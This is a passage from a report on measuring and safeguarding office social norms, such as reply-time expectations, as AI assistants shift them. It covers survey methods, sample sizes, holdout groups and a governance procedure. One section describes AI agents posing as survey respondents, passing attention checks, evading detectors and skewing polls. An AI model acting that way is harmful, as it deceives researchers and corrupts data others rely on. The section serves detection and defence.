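If the office asks "How fast should colleagues reply?", it collects only opinions. On Bicchieri's account, a survey needs separate questions about what people do, what they think is right, what they believe others do, and what they believe others approve of. The office could ask all four about one situation, in which a teammate sends a colleague a routine question at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday and the colleague answers without an AI assistant.

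| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| How long do you usually take to answer a question like this? | The respondent's own behavior |
| In your own view, what is the longest a colleague may take? | Personal opinion |
| How long do most people here usually take? | Empirical expectation |
| What would most people here say is the longest a colleague may take? | Normative expectation |

The last two answers describe the norm, and the first two help to interpret it. If staff would personally accept 24 hours but believe their colleagues would accept only 18, publishing the results may be enough to raise the norm again. If both figures have fallen to 18, people's own views have changed too, so there is no misunderstanding to correct.

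Another question can test whether people's conduct depends on what they expect others to do and accept, as it must for a norm: "Suppose most people here took 30 hours and thought that was fine. How long would you take?" Someone who would still answer within two hours is following a habit or a personal principle.

### Paying people to predict each other's answers

Respondents may revert to their own opinion when asked about other people's. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) gave respondents a financial incentive to avoid this. They described a choice to 199 people who would never have to make it themselves. In one version, a person has $10 and may give some of it to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both start with $5, and the first person may give money to the stranger or take money from them.

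Respondents rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. They left out a neutral option because respondents might all have picked it as an easy way to match one another.

To compare actions, Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them. Ending up with $8 and leaving the stranger $2 scored −0.44 if it meant giving $2, but −0.67 if it meant taking $3. The final split is the same, so the difference must come from how people judge giving and taking. The scores also helped predict how other people behaved when playing for real money. Krupka and Weber estimate that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately.

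In the office, respondents could rate replies that arrive after different delays. The figures below are invented. If 100 people rate a reply that arrives after 20 hours, and 30 call it very appropriate, 45 somewhat appropriate, 15 somewhat inappropriate and 10 very inappropriate, its score is 0.30.

| Reply arrives after | Score before the assistants | Score after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.90 | 0.60 |
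| 20 hours | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 28 hours | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 36 hours | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| 48 hours | −0.95 | −1.00 |

The norm is the delay at which the score crosses zero, estimated by drawing a straight line between neighboring scores. Before the assistants, the norm was 24 hours, and after 20 rounds it was 18 hours.

The bonus rewards respondents for agreeing with each other, whatever their reasons. "Within a day" is such an obvious answer that respondents might keep choosing it after the norm has changed, because they expect everyone else to choose it. The office should therefore ask the unpaid questions as well, and investigate if the two sets of answers start to diverge.

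### Whom to ask, and about what

A returning panel, in which the same people answer every time, lets the developer see whether individuals have changed. It also requires fewer people, because lasting differences between them cancel out. But people drop out, and those who stay may come to think about reply times more than their colleagues do. Drawing a new sample each time avoids both problems and also picks up the effect of staff turnover. A sensible compromise is to fill half of each sample with returning members and half with new people. If the two groups give different answers despite coming from the same teams, taking part has probably affected the returning members.

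The survey should also mix repeated situations with new ones. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, propose that developers add every new failure they discover to a growing set of test cases while they revise a model's instructions. In their study of 16 people, this led to larger test sets and more specific instructions than the ordinary way of working. A norm survey should grow in the same way, but a developer can measure change only on the situations that both rounds share. Suppose the answers for 20 routine situations average 24 hours, and the next survey adds five urgent situations that average 6. The overall average drops to 20.4 hours even though nobody's expectations have changed.

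Quick answers are a fair measure of the current norm, since people rarely deliberate before deciding that a colleague is late. To measure the endorsed norm, people must first hear how the assistants have influenced them and discuss it. The office can measure both by asking everyone first, then having a smaller group hear this history, debate it and answer again. The learner should not treat the smaller group's new answers as what the whole office expects, because the rest of the staff haven't had the discussion.

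Respondents' stake in the answer may matter less than one would think. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) used Krupka and Weber's method with givers, recipients and uninvolved observers, and found much the same norm in each group. Workplaces can be more divided. Krupka and Weber describe a study by Burks and Krupka that used the method in a financial firm to compare advisers' and supervisors' norms for dealing with clients. Mismatches in perceived norms were associated with dissatisfaction at work. The office should sample both people who mostly wait for answers and people who mostly write them, and report the two groups separately until it knows that they agree.

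### When judges see AI output first

Developers often ask people to judge a model's output, and seeing that output can change the standard people judge by. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this criteria drift. In that study, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to write automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organizations in 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad while software searched for checks that agreed with their grades.

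As they graded more outputs, participants redefined some of their criteria and added others. Several wanted to change earlier grades. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria noticed rules missing from the model's instructions, and another said afterward that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

These remarks suggest that people were discovering what they wanted, which is good. But people may also lower a standard because they see the model can't meet it, or adopt one because the model does. A language model also suggested criteria to all nine participants. The study had no group that judged human work, so its results can't separate learning from AI influence. With nine volunteers recruited on Twitter, the study is better evidence that criteria drift exists than of how common it is.

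The office can separate the two with an experiment. Before seeing anything from an assistant, half the respondents, chosen at random, state how long a reply may take. The other half answer the same question after looking at ten of the assistant's replies and their timing. The difference between the two groups' answers is the immediate effect of seeing the output. In the regular survey, the office should always ask the question without examples first and show examples later, when people are trying to work out the details of a norm for assistants.

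### Public-input exercises by developers

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an early exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and later added one of them, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Because this was a single round, it shows what people wanted in 2023 but not whether their expectations have changed since.

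In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw 5 to 20 chatbot requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four AI-written answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

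OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking closer to people's choices. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, catching some things the model missed, such as a wish for the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

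In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking again with a follow-up that brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones. In the first round, people had rated and written criteria for a good answer to each request, such as presenting both sides of an argument. The follow-up tested whether those criteria predicted how people would rank new answers. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons in individual rankings, where guessing would give 50%, and about 75% in the crowd's combined ranking.

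The returning participants saw only conversations they had rated before, but they ranked a different set of answers, so the follow-up doesn't measure whether their judgments changed. If they had also ranked the original four answers again, Hitzig and colleagues would have had a first estimate of how far people's judgments had moved, or at least of how consistently people answer. The criteria may already reflect AI conduct, because participants wrote them after reading four AI answers. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that it is still investing in such exercises.

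Some general surveys already repeat their questions. The Collective Intelligence Project runs a recurring international survey on AI called Global Dialogues. In the United States, the Pew Research Center asked adults the same question about AI in daily life in December 2022 and again in summer 2023. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. But Pew's question measures how people feel about AI, whereas a norm learner needs repeated questions about what people expect of one another.

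### How many people to ask, and how often

Suppose a company with many offices wants to detect a change of δ hours between two surveys, and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ hours. With fresh samples, each survey needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If σ is 8 hours, somewhat more than the 6 hours assumed earlier for a single office, detecting a change of 1 hour takes about 1,000 people in each survey. A returning panel needs 1 − r times as many, where r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds. The table assumes r = 0.7.

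| Change to detect | People per survey, fresh samples | People per survey, returning panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 hours | 250 | 75 |
| 4 hours | 63 | 19 |

These numbers hold only if people answer independently. If the company samples whole teams like those in the holdout experiment, it needs 2.8 times as many people. It should also expect some people not to return, since almost a third of OpenAI's original participants did not take part in the follow-up.

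How often to ask people again depends on how fast the norm drifts. Without safeguards, the reply-time norm falls by 0.31 hours a round, so it takes about 3.2 rounds to fall by 1 hour, the smallest change that a survey of 1,000 people can reliably detect. A survey before then will usually be inconclusive. The office's written target requires a vote before the norm moves by more than two hours, which takes 6.4 rounds. A survey every four to six rounds is therefore about right. In general, the interval should lie between δ/v and T/v, where δ is the smallest change the survey can reliably detect, v is the speed of drift, and T is the largest change the office will tolerate before it acts.

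Nobody knows v at the start, so it is safer to plan for the fastest plausible drift. If people followed the assistants twice as closely (a = 0.2), the norm would fall by 0.59 hours a round, and the office would have to ask every two or three rounds. The office can ask less often once a few surveys show slower drift. Whatever the schedule, it should also run a survey just before any update to the assistants and another some weeks after.

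A company could also spread its respondents over more surveys. With 2,000 people and four rounds, it could ask 1,000 at the start and 1,000 at the end, or 400 in each of five surveys. If the norm falls steadily, the two large surveys estimate the total change with a standard error of 0.36 hours, compared with 0.51 hours for the five small ones. The five small surveys are better at showing when a sudden change began.

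Tracking many norms brings false alarms. If the office tests ten unrelated norms at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The office should ask a second sample about that norm before it changes anything.

### Answers that AI wrote

Survey answers are useful as an anchor only if people gave them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to summarize a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a rate of around 30% on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Asking people directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image to prevent copying cut the rate from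 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 people whose answers contained obvious traces of AI use, only 11 admitted it. These figures are old, and summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how many people would use AI to answer a question that takes one number.

The concern has since shifted from people who use chatbots to software that completes the whole survey. According to the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It kept a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and could shift a poll's results when instructed to.

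An AI respondent can do this, but there may not be many of them. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood did not show an agent keeping an account over time on a survey platform, where the company checks identities and looks for odd patterns. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. A study by Prolific staff and academics, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood points out that Prolific paid for the study and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. One of Rothschild's co-authors also works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it.

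The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on several kinds of AI agent. Five tests worked:

- software that looks for inhuman typing, such as a perfectly even rhythm;
- a question that a language model can answer but hardly any person can;
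- two hidden instructions, in transparent text that only software reads, to give an odd answer;
- reCAPTCHA, a commercial bot detector that runs in the background.

Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures must come from people who pasted text or looked up answers, so the rates don't show how many participants were AI agents.

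An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the researchers never caught, although the expert didn't try to get it past reCAPTCHA. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1. That makes fraud for money unprofitable at present, but it wouldn't deter someone who wanted to change the survey's result. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep varying the tests.

The researchers also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and the contamination affected this moral judgment. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Mechanical Turk workers' average rating was well above that of people tested in person until the researchers removed the flagged responses. A developer tracking opinions of AI use would have concluded from the unfiltered data that Mechanical Turk workers are unusually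 tolerant of it.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, worry about surveys that track social change because an agent can answer fluently about a product it has never used. An agent can also say how soon a colleague should reply without ever having waited for a reply. Suppose people still expect an answer within 24 hours and AI respondents always say 18. If the share of AI respondents rises from 2% to 20% between surveys, the average falls from 23.88 hours to 22.80. A survey of 1,000 respondents would probably report this as a real change. If AI respondents always said 24 while people moved from 24 to 18, the same 20% share would hide 1.2 hours of the six-hour fall.

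Fraud by human respondents does similar damage. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who answered in poor English for money. Someone who pretends to work in an office like the one under study will report another group's norm or no norm at all.

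An office that surveys its own staff knows who they are, so the main risk is that someone will ask a chatbot how to answer. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may not detect this. The bonus for matching others could encourage it, because people who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree. The office can limit the survey to a few numerical questions, ask some staff the same questions face to face and compare the two sets of answers. It should offer the bonus only in supervised sessions.

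Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, recommend spoken answers and live video sessions as the strongest check, but these take staff time and intrude on privacy. Reminders about AI can also make people suspicious and change how they behave. Rilla and colleagues list such reactions as one form of contamination, along with habits that people bring from earlier use of AI. Detection tests can't remove those habits, because the person answering is real.

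### Answers from people whom AI has already influenced

The reply-time example shows how much this matters. Suppose the office surveys everyone in every round, all the answers are honest, and the learner gives them a weight of L. The only difference from the fixed reference set is that the current expectation h′ takes the place of the stored 24 hours:

m′ = (1 − L)[(1 − p)h′ + p(m − d)] + Lh′

This is the same as reducing the AI share of the data from p to p(1 − L). With L = 0.5, the share falls from 40% to 20%, and the norm falls by ad/(1 − p(1 − L)(1 − a)) = 0.2/0.82 ≈ 0.24 hours a round.

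| What the learner uses as its reference | Weight L | Drift per round in the long run (hours) | h after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.31 | 17.93 |
| Current answers | 0.25 | 0.27 | 18.62 |
| Current answers | 0.5 | 0.24 | 19.18 |
| Current answers | 1 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| The original answer of 24 hours | 0.5 | 0 | 21.13 |

Even if the learner uses only perfect survey answers, the norm falls by 0.20 hours a round, as it does with a perfect filter. Fresh answers correct the learner's mistakes about people's current expectations but cannot restore their earlier ones.

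Using fresh answers allows deliberate changes to last. If the staff agree to move from 20 hours to 26, as in the earlier example, and current answers have a weight of 0.5, about 5.3 of the six extra hours last, apart from the continuing drift, whereas none last with the fixed reference.

A developer who compares each survey only with the previous one will probably miss the drift. Detecting a fall of 0.24 hours between consecutive rounds would take about 17,000 people per survey. After 20 rounds, the total fall since the first survey is 4.8 hours, and about 50 people per survey would be enough to detect it. The developer should therefore compare every survey with the first one too, which is another reason never to overwrite old answers.

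## Running the safeguards together and reading their disagreements

Comparing each survey with the first shows how far a norm has moved, but not why. An office that runs all five safeguards has several measurements of the same norm, and the differences between them help identify the cause. This works only if someone collects the measurements in a fixed order and the office has agreed beforehand who may act on them.

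### An operating procedure

Dividing the work among three parties helps. The developer runs the learner and proposes changes. A staff panel, with members from every team, decides what the norm is. A custodian from outside the development team keeps the reference set, runs the surveys and can block an update.

Before deployment:

1. The panel writes down the target and the custodian surveys the staff. The answers become the fixed reference set, and the custodian locks part of it away for testing.
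2. The developer draws lots to decide which teams will wait for assistants, and turns on the labels that record who chose the timing of each reply.
3. The assistants run for two weeks without sending anything. The developer compares the times at which they would have replied with the norm in their instructions, and corrects any consistent difference.
4. The panel sets an alarm level for each norm, such as two hours for reply times.

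At each update:

1. The developer estimates the norm from the raw log, and again from the filtered log with extra weight on human-only exchanges.
2. The developer combines the filtered estimate with a reference value, which is the newest survey answer plus the estimated shift caused by AI.
3. The custodian tests the proposed norm against both the original reference set and the newest one the panel has approved.
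4. A panel member approves or rejects the proposal in writing. The record contains the old and new norms, the data and weights behind them, and the member's name.

At each survey round:

1. The custodian puts the same questions to the teams with assistants and to the holdout teams, and asks some people face to face.
2. The custodian recalculates the AI-caused shift and compares the answers with the previous survey and the first one.
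3. The panel decides whether the target should move, under the approval rule in the written target, and records its reasons.

When an alarm goes off:

1. The custodian freezes the norm. The assistants keep working, with the last approved norm as a fixed instruction.
2. The developer looks for faults in the data, such as missing labels or a detector that no longer works, before anyone draws conclusions about people.
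3. The custodian compares the readings, and the panel decides what to do. The record states the most likely cause and what evidence would show that the panel was wrong.

Parts of this procedure already exist in software that does not deal with social norms. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from experts' feedback. Code checks each proposed rule, and no rule takes effect until a person approves it. The model cannot skip the check because it is in code, not in the model's instructions. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for changes in an agent's persona. The monitor gives each alert an identifier, lets users mark the alert as right or wrong, and tests any revised set of reference examples alongside the original set.

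If staff also rate the assistants, every survey round should ask them to rate one old assistant reply again, to check whether their standards have shifted. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Between the two rounds, the experimenters tuned their system to the first ratings, and its second batch appeared to score better. But participants also rated the same human-written idea both times, without knowing it would be repeated, and its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. Once the experimenters allowed for that rise, the system's gain disappeared. The rise could be chance (P = 0.12), so the study casts doubt on the gain but doesn't prove that standards moved.

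### What each disagreement points to

| Readings that differ | Likely cause | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log and filtered log | Direct route | The filter removes some people's messages more than others' |
| People with assistants and holdout group | Indirect route | The groups already differed at the start |
| Holdout group and fixed reference | A change people made themselves, or spillover | The survey changed its wording or its sample |
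| What people do and what they say is expected | Conduct that people don't endorse | AI systems or careless respondents answered the survey |

The last comparison needs a baseline, because people usually answer well before a reply would count as late. The comparison should therefore track whether the gap between conduct and expectation has changed. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) shows how to collect data on both. Groups of three people and one programmed agent played ten rounds of a game in which members contribute to a common fund. The researchers recorded what people contributed and asked them how appropriate each level of contribution was, and what they expected others to do and approve of.

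Agreement between readings can mislead too. A bad filter leaves the filtered log close to the raw one, so the custodian should check the filter's error rates before interpreting a small gap.

### A case with four readings

Suppose the assistants have run for a year in the office with the new client, and the reply-time alarm has gone off. All the figures are invented.

| Reading | Before the assistants (hours) | Now (hours) |
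|---|---|---|
| Usual reply time in teams with assistants, raw log | 20 | 11.2 |
| Usual reply time in teams with assistants, filtered log | 20 | 12 |
| Longest acceptable wait, teams with assistants | 24 | 18 |
| Longest acceptable wait, holdout teams | 24 | 21 |

The average reply times in the two logs differ by 0.8 hours because the assistants send 40% of the replies and take 10 hours on average, while people take 12. This difference comes through the direct route, which the filter already handles.

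The teams with assistants accept a wait three hours shorter than the holdout teams do. The assistants were assigned by lot, so the indirect route is the likely cause of the difference.

The holdout teams' own expectations have moved three hours from the reference. The custodian separates the members who work for the new client, about two thirds, and finds that they now expect a reply within 20 hours, while the rest expect one within 23. This suggests that about one hour of the shift spilled over from colleagues with assistants and the other two came from the client. But if the holdout teams have 50 members, only about 17 don't work for the client. The average for those 17 would have a margin of error of nearly three hours, so the one-hour estimate of spillover is little more than a guess.

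People now reply eight hours faster than they used to, while the wait they consider acceptable has shortened by six hours. Face-to-face interviews give the same 18 hours as the survey, so the survey is probably not contaminated. People seem to be answering faster than they think they have to.

The best estimate is that AI caused four of the six hours, three measured directly and one through spillover, so the norm without AI would be 22 hours. AI's effect could be as small as two hours or as large as six or seven. The panel can act before settling this, because the norm has moved by more than the two hours that require a vote, whatever the cause.

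The panel first keeps the norm at 18 hours for the assistants' own replies and has the developer stop them from replying early. Nobody then waits longer than they expect to, and the assistants no longer pull expectations down. For reminders, the assistants use 22 hours, so that they don't chase people who would have been on time without AI's influence. The staff then hear the estimate and its uncertainty, look at what they said beforehand about a shorter limit, and vote. The holdout teams vote too, since the norm applies to them. If most people in every team choose 20 hours, the assistants use 20 for both purposes and the custodian opens a new dated reference set.

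If holdout staff who don't work for the client had also expected a reply within 21 hours, working for the client could not have explained their change. The panel would have had to consider that AI caused all six hours, or that something else affected the whole office.

### The combined result in the reply-time example

The original reply-time example, without the client, shows what the combination can achieve. Let N be what people would expect without AI, which is 24 hours. The true AI-caused shift is N − h, and the developer's estimate recovers a share q of it. In the case above, the holdout comparison alone finds three hours out of four, so q = 0.75. The reference value from the update procedure, h′ + q(N − h′), has weight L:

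m′ = (1 − L)[(1 − p)h′ + p(m − d)] + L[h′ + q(N − h′)]

As with the fixed reference, expectations settle when m − d = h. The rule then reduces to m = h + Lq(N − h), and since m is also h + d,

N − h = d/(Lq).

With d = 2, the AI-caused shift settles at 2/(Lq) hours. The table uses L = 0.5.

| Share of the shift recovered, q | Shift after 20 rounds (hours) | Shift in the end (hours) |
|---|---|---|
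| 1 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 0 | 4.8 | No limit |

After 20 rounds, a poor estimate looks almost as good as a perfect one. The difference shows up later, so we would learn little from a trial of a few months about whether the estimate is good enough.

As with the fixed reference, the AI share of the data affects only the speed of the drift, so filtering and giving human-only exchanges extra weight don't change where it stops. With q = 0.75, the earlier filter that leaves a 6.6% AI share reduces the shift after 20 rounds from 3.2 hours to 2.9, but the shift still ends at 5.3 hours.

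The combination handles people's own changes better than a fixed reference does. Suppose the shift has settled at four hours with q = 1, and the staff then decide to allow six more hours to help part-time colleagues. Both h and N rise by six. Expectations go from 20 to 26, dip to about 25.3 while the learner catches up, and return to 26. The whole change also lasts at lower values of q above zero, as long as the estimate attributes none of it to AI.

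If the estimate wrongly attributes a share u of a human change to AI, the office eventually loses u/q of that change. With q = 0.75 and u = 0.25, it loses two of the six hours. This error could occur if only the teams with assistants adopted the longer limit, because a comparison with the holdout teams would count the difference as AI influence. A fixed reference is the extreme case, where q and u both equal 1 and none of the change lasts.

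*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) shows that assistants that hold people to their past values can also leave them further behind changing circumstances. In its model, circumstances change steadily, people adapt, and each person's assistant pulls them toward its picture of their earlier values. People then lag behind their circumstances by 1 + α/λ times as much as they would without AI, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person. At the paper's default values, both 0.1, the lag doubles. If the assistant updated its picture at a fifth of that speed, the lag would be six times as large as without AI.

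In this model, the distance between people and their assistants doesn't depend on α, so people can stay close to an assistant, and go on trusting it, while it holds them back. These results come from equations and simulations with assumed values, so they don't show how strongly real assistants influence people, but they give the panel a reason to retire old targets promptly.

### Which assumptions matter

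The bound of 2/(Lq) hours assumes that people respond in proportion to the distance between their expectations and the assistants' conduct, that there is one norm, and that d and q stay constant. Some departures from these assumptions would only change the figure. If people objected once replies became too fast, the drift would stop sooner. Two teams would each need their own calculation. An update that raised d from two hours to three would raise the final shift from 5.3 hours to 8 at q = 0.75.

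A falling q would remove the bound, and a holdout group can easily make q fall. Suppose, as in the earlier spillover example, that the holdout group moves 5% of the way toward everyone else's expectations in each round, and that the developer uses the measured difference without adjusting it for spillover. When the drift slows, the holdout group catches up, so the measured difference shrinks, the correction weakens, and the drift resumes. With L = 0.5, the norm keeps falling indefinitely by 0.11 hours a round, compared with 0.24 hours with survey answers alone. The developer therefore needs to re-estimate spillover periodically, using offices that differ in how many people have assistants.

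The most reliable improvement is to reduce d, the gap between the norm the assistants have learned and what they do. Every drift figure in the example is proportional to d. If the assistants replied half an hour early instead of two hours early, the final shift at q = 0.25 would be 4 hours instead of 16, the same shift that a perfect estimate gives with the two-hour gap. The developer can measure d from the assistants' own records without surveying anyone. The gap is harder to measure for politeness, because timestamps don't show it, but raters can compare an assistant's messages with the norm in its instructions.

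### Models of retraining on social data

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) analyzes a similar loop, in which people pass distorted information to one another, an AI system retrains on the result, and its output reaches people again. The outcome depends on the share of distortion among people that their own communication carries into the next round, and on how much distortion people take in for each unit of distortion in the AI system's output. Distortion dies out if these two quantities add up to less than 1 and grows if they add up to more than 1.

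This is a condition on the spectral radius, the factor by which the whole loop multiplies a distortion each round in the long run. Suppose people get 40% of their information from AI, checking removes 10% of any distortion, and resharing among people multiplies distortion by 1.1. The first quantity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.594 and the second is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. They total 0.954, so distortion slowly disappears. If resharing multiplied distortion by 1.3, the total would be 1.062 and distortion would grow, unless a filter removed at least 17% of the AI system's distortion before it reached people. The share of older data in each retraining doesn't affect the condition, because those data carry the old distortions.

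With survey answers alone, the reply-time example lies on this boundary. People keep nine tenths of any past shift, and the assistants, which have learned the shift, add back the other tenth. Nothing in the loop removes the shift, and the assistants' early replies add to it every round, so the norm falls steadily. The estimated shift in the reference value brings the factor below 1. With L = 0.5, the factor is 0.94 for q = 1 but 0.98 for q = 0.25, which is why the full harm from a poor estimate takes so long to appear.

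The filter in Bos and Bosi's model also acts earlier, correcting AI output before people see it. The office's filter keeps AI conduct out of the learner's data after people have seen it. The office's equivalent of their filter is a smaller d. In the version of their model where the AI system's error is constant, halving the error that reaches people halves the final distortion.

Bos and Bosi measure distortion as distance from the truth and present no data on real networks. To apply their measure to a norm, an office would have to replace the truth with its chosen target.

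*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more hopeful about retraining in general. It concludes that if any part of people's behavior is independent of the model, suitably controlled retraining finds that part, even when the model's influence is much larger. The reply-time example has no independent part, because the people in it forget why they wanted a day. If they moved 5% of the way back toward 24 hours in every round for their own reasons, the drift would stop at 6.7 hours without any safeguard.

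But Hardt's result is that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives, and the absolute numbers can still change. A learner could remain right that urgent messages need faster answers than routine ones even if both time limits fell by half, but an assistant that sends reminders needs the actual number of hours.

Hardt also offers an easy check. If feedback is constant, a developer can calculate its strength from two successive updates. For example, if the learner's estimates go from 24 to 22 to 21 hours, the second change is half the first, so the learner is heading for 20. The check fails if people change at the same time. If a new client had lowered the third estimate to 20, the two changes would be equal, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the drift had no end.

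### Failures that the safeguards share

Five safeguards protect less than their number suggests if they fail for the same reason. For example, the staff who answer surveys may also be the ones who agree to go without an assistant and who write their messages by hand. Suppose patient people, who expect a reply within 30 hours, make up a fifth of the office but half of the people in every source, and everyone else expects a reply within 22.5 hours. The true average is 24 hours, but every source gives 26.25. Because the sources agree, the panel would treat the wrong figure as confirmed. To find the error, the custodian can draw a small random sample from the payroll list and interview everyone in it, including those who never answer surveys.

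An AI model can cause a similar failure if it both filters the data and estimates what people would do without AI. If it mistakes polished AI drafts for human writing, it will leave AI conduct in the data and then underestimate the shift AI has caused. In the case with four readings, a filter that missed half of the assistants' replies would put the usual human reply time at 11.5 hours instead of 12. The office should filter with activity logs where it can, and estimate the shift with a simple comparison of averages that anyone can check.

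Some errors are also too small to trigger any single alarm. Assistants may be slightly more prompt, more formal and more agreeable than people across many norms, yet shift each norm by less than its alarm level. The custodian should look at all the norms together. If ten unrelated norms had changed only by chance, the probability that all ten would move toward the assistants' behavior would be 1 in 1,024. Norms within one office are rarely unrelated, so the probability is higher, but such a pattern would still justify an investigation.

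### Evidence for the combination

No published study appears to have tested several of these safeguards together on a system that learns norms. Carroll and colleagues come closest with a recommender method that combines an estimate of natural changes with a penalty, but they tested it only in simulation. They warn that the method will also penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of acceptable changes is complete.

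In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used provenance labels to train two small language models to count an observation once, however many reports repeated it. After eight reports that added no evidence, one model's belief shifted enough to turn 50% into 73% with ordinary training, but only into 52% with the new training. The models still responded to new evidence. The improvement also held in a simulated feedback loop where greater confidence in the model led simulated people to repeat its claims more often. For the office, this suggests recording when several messages repeat one assistant's reply. But the experiment used artificial questions that had true answers, and the provenance labels were always correct. A model trained this way might trust a wrong label just as readily.

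Other tests cover one safeguard at a time. In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025), a language model was retrained on its own output for five generations. When a filter kept only the better outputs, the model improved by 6.6% on a measure of overlap with reference texts. It got worse by 3.5% without a filter and by 4.2% with a random one. The quality filter did not select for human origin, so it could favor well-written AI conduct. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that retraining needs reference data to be stable even when people choose which outputs to keep. This supports keeping a reference alongside human approval, although the proof concerns generated content, not expectations.

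| Safeguard | Route addressed | Main cost | Main failure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set | Both, in part | Resists changes people make themselves | Goes out of date | Strong for generative models, none for norms |
| Filtering by provenance | Direct | Logging and checking every decision | Leaves in people whom AI has changed | Good for prose, weak for other conduct |
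| Extra weight for human-only interactions | Direct | Less precise estimates | Relies on an unusual minority | Proofs that assume no consistent bias |
| Estimate of the norm without AI | Indirect | Some teams go without assistants | Spillover hides part of the shift | Good for short-term effects, little on norms over months |
| Repeated elicitation | Direct, in part; reveals total change when compared with the first survey | Staff time | Records expectations that AI has already changed | Good for measuring a norm once, little on repeated use |
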